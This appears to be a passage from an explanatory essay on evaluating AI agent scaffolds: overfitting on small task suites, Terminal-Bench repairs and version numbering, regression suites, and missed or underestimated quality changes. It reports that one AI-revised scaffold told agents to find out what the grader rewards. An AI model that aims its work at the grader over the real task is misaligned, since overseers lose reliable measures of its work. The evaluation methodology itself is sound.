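A team that tries many edits on the same tasks will sometimes keep one that was only lucky. Given the run-to-run variation that Bjarnason and colleagues measured on SWE-bench Verified, an unchanged agent's score on 30 such tasks has a standard deviation of about 6 points. If a team tries 20 useless edits and runs each once, the best will look about 11 points better than it is. The team can catch this by running the winner again, but it needs new tasks to find out whether an edit helps only on the original 30.

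Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, had language models rewrite a simple scaffold. The models used 45 Terminal-Bench tasks to develop new versions and 10 others to choose the best. On the remaining 34 tasks, the average success rate across three models was 63.2 percent both before and after the rewriting. When all 89 tasks served for both development and testing, the average rose from 67.6 to 69.7 percent. The team concludes that the rewritten scaffolds overfit, meaning they suited the development tasks but not others. That is possible, but 34 tasks are too few to distinguish a gain of 2 points from no gain.

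*Beyond Final Scores* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested research agents on 36 long tasks in AI research and engineering, scored from 0 to 1. Claude Opus 4.8 watched another model work on three tasks about optimising computer systems and revised its scaffold over four rounds. The new scaffold raised the average score by 0.12 on those three tasks and by 0.06 on the other tasks of the same type. With a different model, GPT-5.5, the gain on that type of task was 0.03. There was no clear gain on unrelated types of task.

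The revised scaffold included general advice to find out what the grader rewards, try a bigger change when progress stalls and protect the best result so far, but it contained no answers. Even general advice can therefore fit some kinds of research better than others. The exact sizes of the gains are uncertain because there were only three development tasks.

*Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) notes that earlier studies also found gains that shrank or disappeared on new tasks. To address this, the paper measures progress only on tasks held out from tuning, also tests on benchmarks that played no part in development, and draws each batch of development tasks from five benchmarks.

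Overfitting is not inevitable. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) examines why agents that repeatedly adjust a machine-learning model using the same validation data overfit little in ordinary research, though in principle they could overfit badly. But validation sets usually contain far more examples than an agent suite has tasks, so a team with 30 tasks has less protection against overfitting.

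A small suite can spare few tasks for a held-out set. If a team sets aside 10 of its 30 tasks, the new version has to win at least six of them and lose none to show a significant gain. Newly reported user failures provide held-out tasks without shrinking the suite, and each one stays fresh until somebody uses it for tuning. The team has to rerun the old version on these tasks alongside the new one, because the original failure may have been bad luck.

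### Corrected tasks and version numbers

Repairing a faulty task makes new scores more accurate but harder to compare with old ones. Buchanan and colleagues ran 19 agents on Terminal-Bench before and after repairs to 28 tasks. The two rankings were very similar (correlation 0.958), although some agents moved by up to three places. The scores changed more. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 gained 12 points, while the two weakest agents scored slightly lower. A team that switched versions without noticing could have mistaken those 12 points for the effect of its own changes to the agent.

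Terminal-Bench now numbers its releases by what users need to do. A new first number, as in version 4.0, means that the tasks or computing resources have changed and users must rerun their agents. A new second number means that only the grader has changed, so users can regrade saved work. A new third number means that old scores remain valid. Regrading instead of rerunning would save a lot of money on long research tasks such as PaperBench's, which cost far more to run than to grade.

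Version 4.0 fixed 19 tasks and removed eight, including two that the latest models solved every time and two with publicly available solutions. It also gave every task an eight-hour limit, which leading models rarely reach.

### A separate suite for old abilities

Anthropic recommends keeping two suites. A capability suite contains tasks that the agent mostly fails, which leaves room to measure improvement. A regression suite contains tasks that the agent should nearly always pass, so a failure there is a sign that an edit has broken something. Once the agent has mastered a capability task, the team can move it to the regression suite.

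A regression suite can be fairly small if it only has to detect widespread damage. Suppose an agent passes every task of a given kind until an edit breaks 10 percent of them. A random sample of 30 such tasks will include at least one broken task 96 percent of the time. If the edit breaks only 1 percent, the chance falls to 26 percent. False alarms are also common unless the agent is very consistent. If it passes each task 98 percent of the time, at least one of the 30 will fail in 45 percent of runs of the suite, even when nothing has changed. The team should therefore rerun a failed task before undoing an edit.

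### When a team's tests missed a fault

In April 2026, Anthropic added an instruction to Claude Code that limited the model to 25 words between tool calls and, in most cases, 100 words in its final answer. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, several weeks of internal testing had revealed no harm. After users complained about quality, the company ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3 percent drop for two models. Anthropic withdrew the instruction four days after releasing it.

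Anthropic doesn't say how many tasks the first tests contained, so the mistake may have come from using too few tasks or from leaving out some kinds of work. On a 30-task suite, a 3-point drop is less than one task, and a single run would probably have missed it. Anthropic now runs a broad suite for each model whenever it changes the main prompt, and tests the effect of each line. It also gradually rolls out changes that might reduce quality.

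The coding company Qodo made the opposite mistake and underestimated an improvement. It was initially unimpressed by Claude Opus 4.5 because its tests gave the model a single attempt at short coding problems, while the model's gains were on longer and more complex work. Adding more short problems would not have revealed those gains. Qodo then built tests in which the model works as an agent.

The team behind Claude's Research feature found one fault in its agent without using an evaluation suite. People who tried early versions noticed that the agent kept choosing websites designed to rank highly in search results over better sources, such as academic papers and personal blogs. The team added guidance on judging sources to the prompts, which helped solve the problem.
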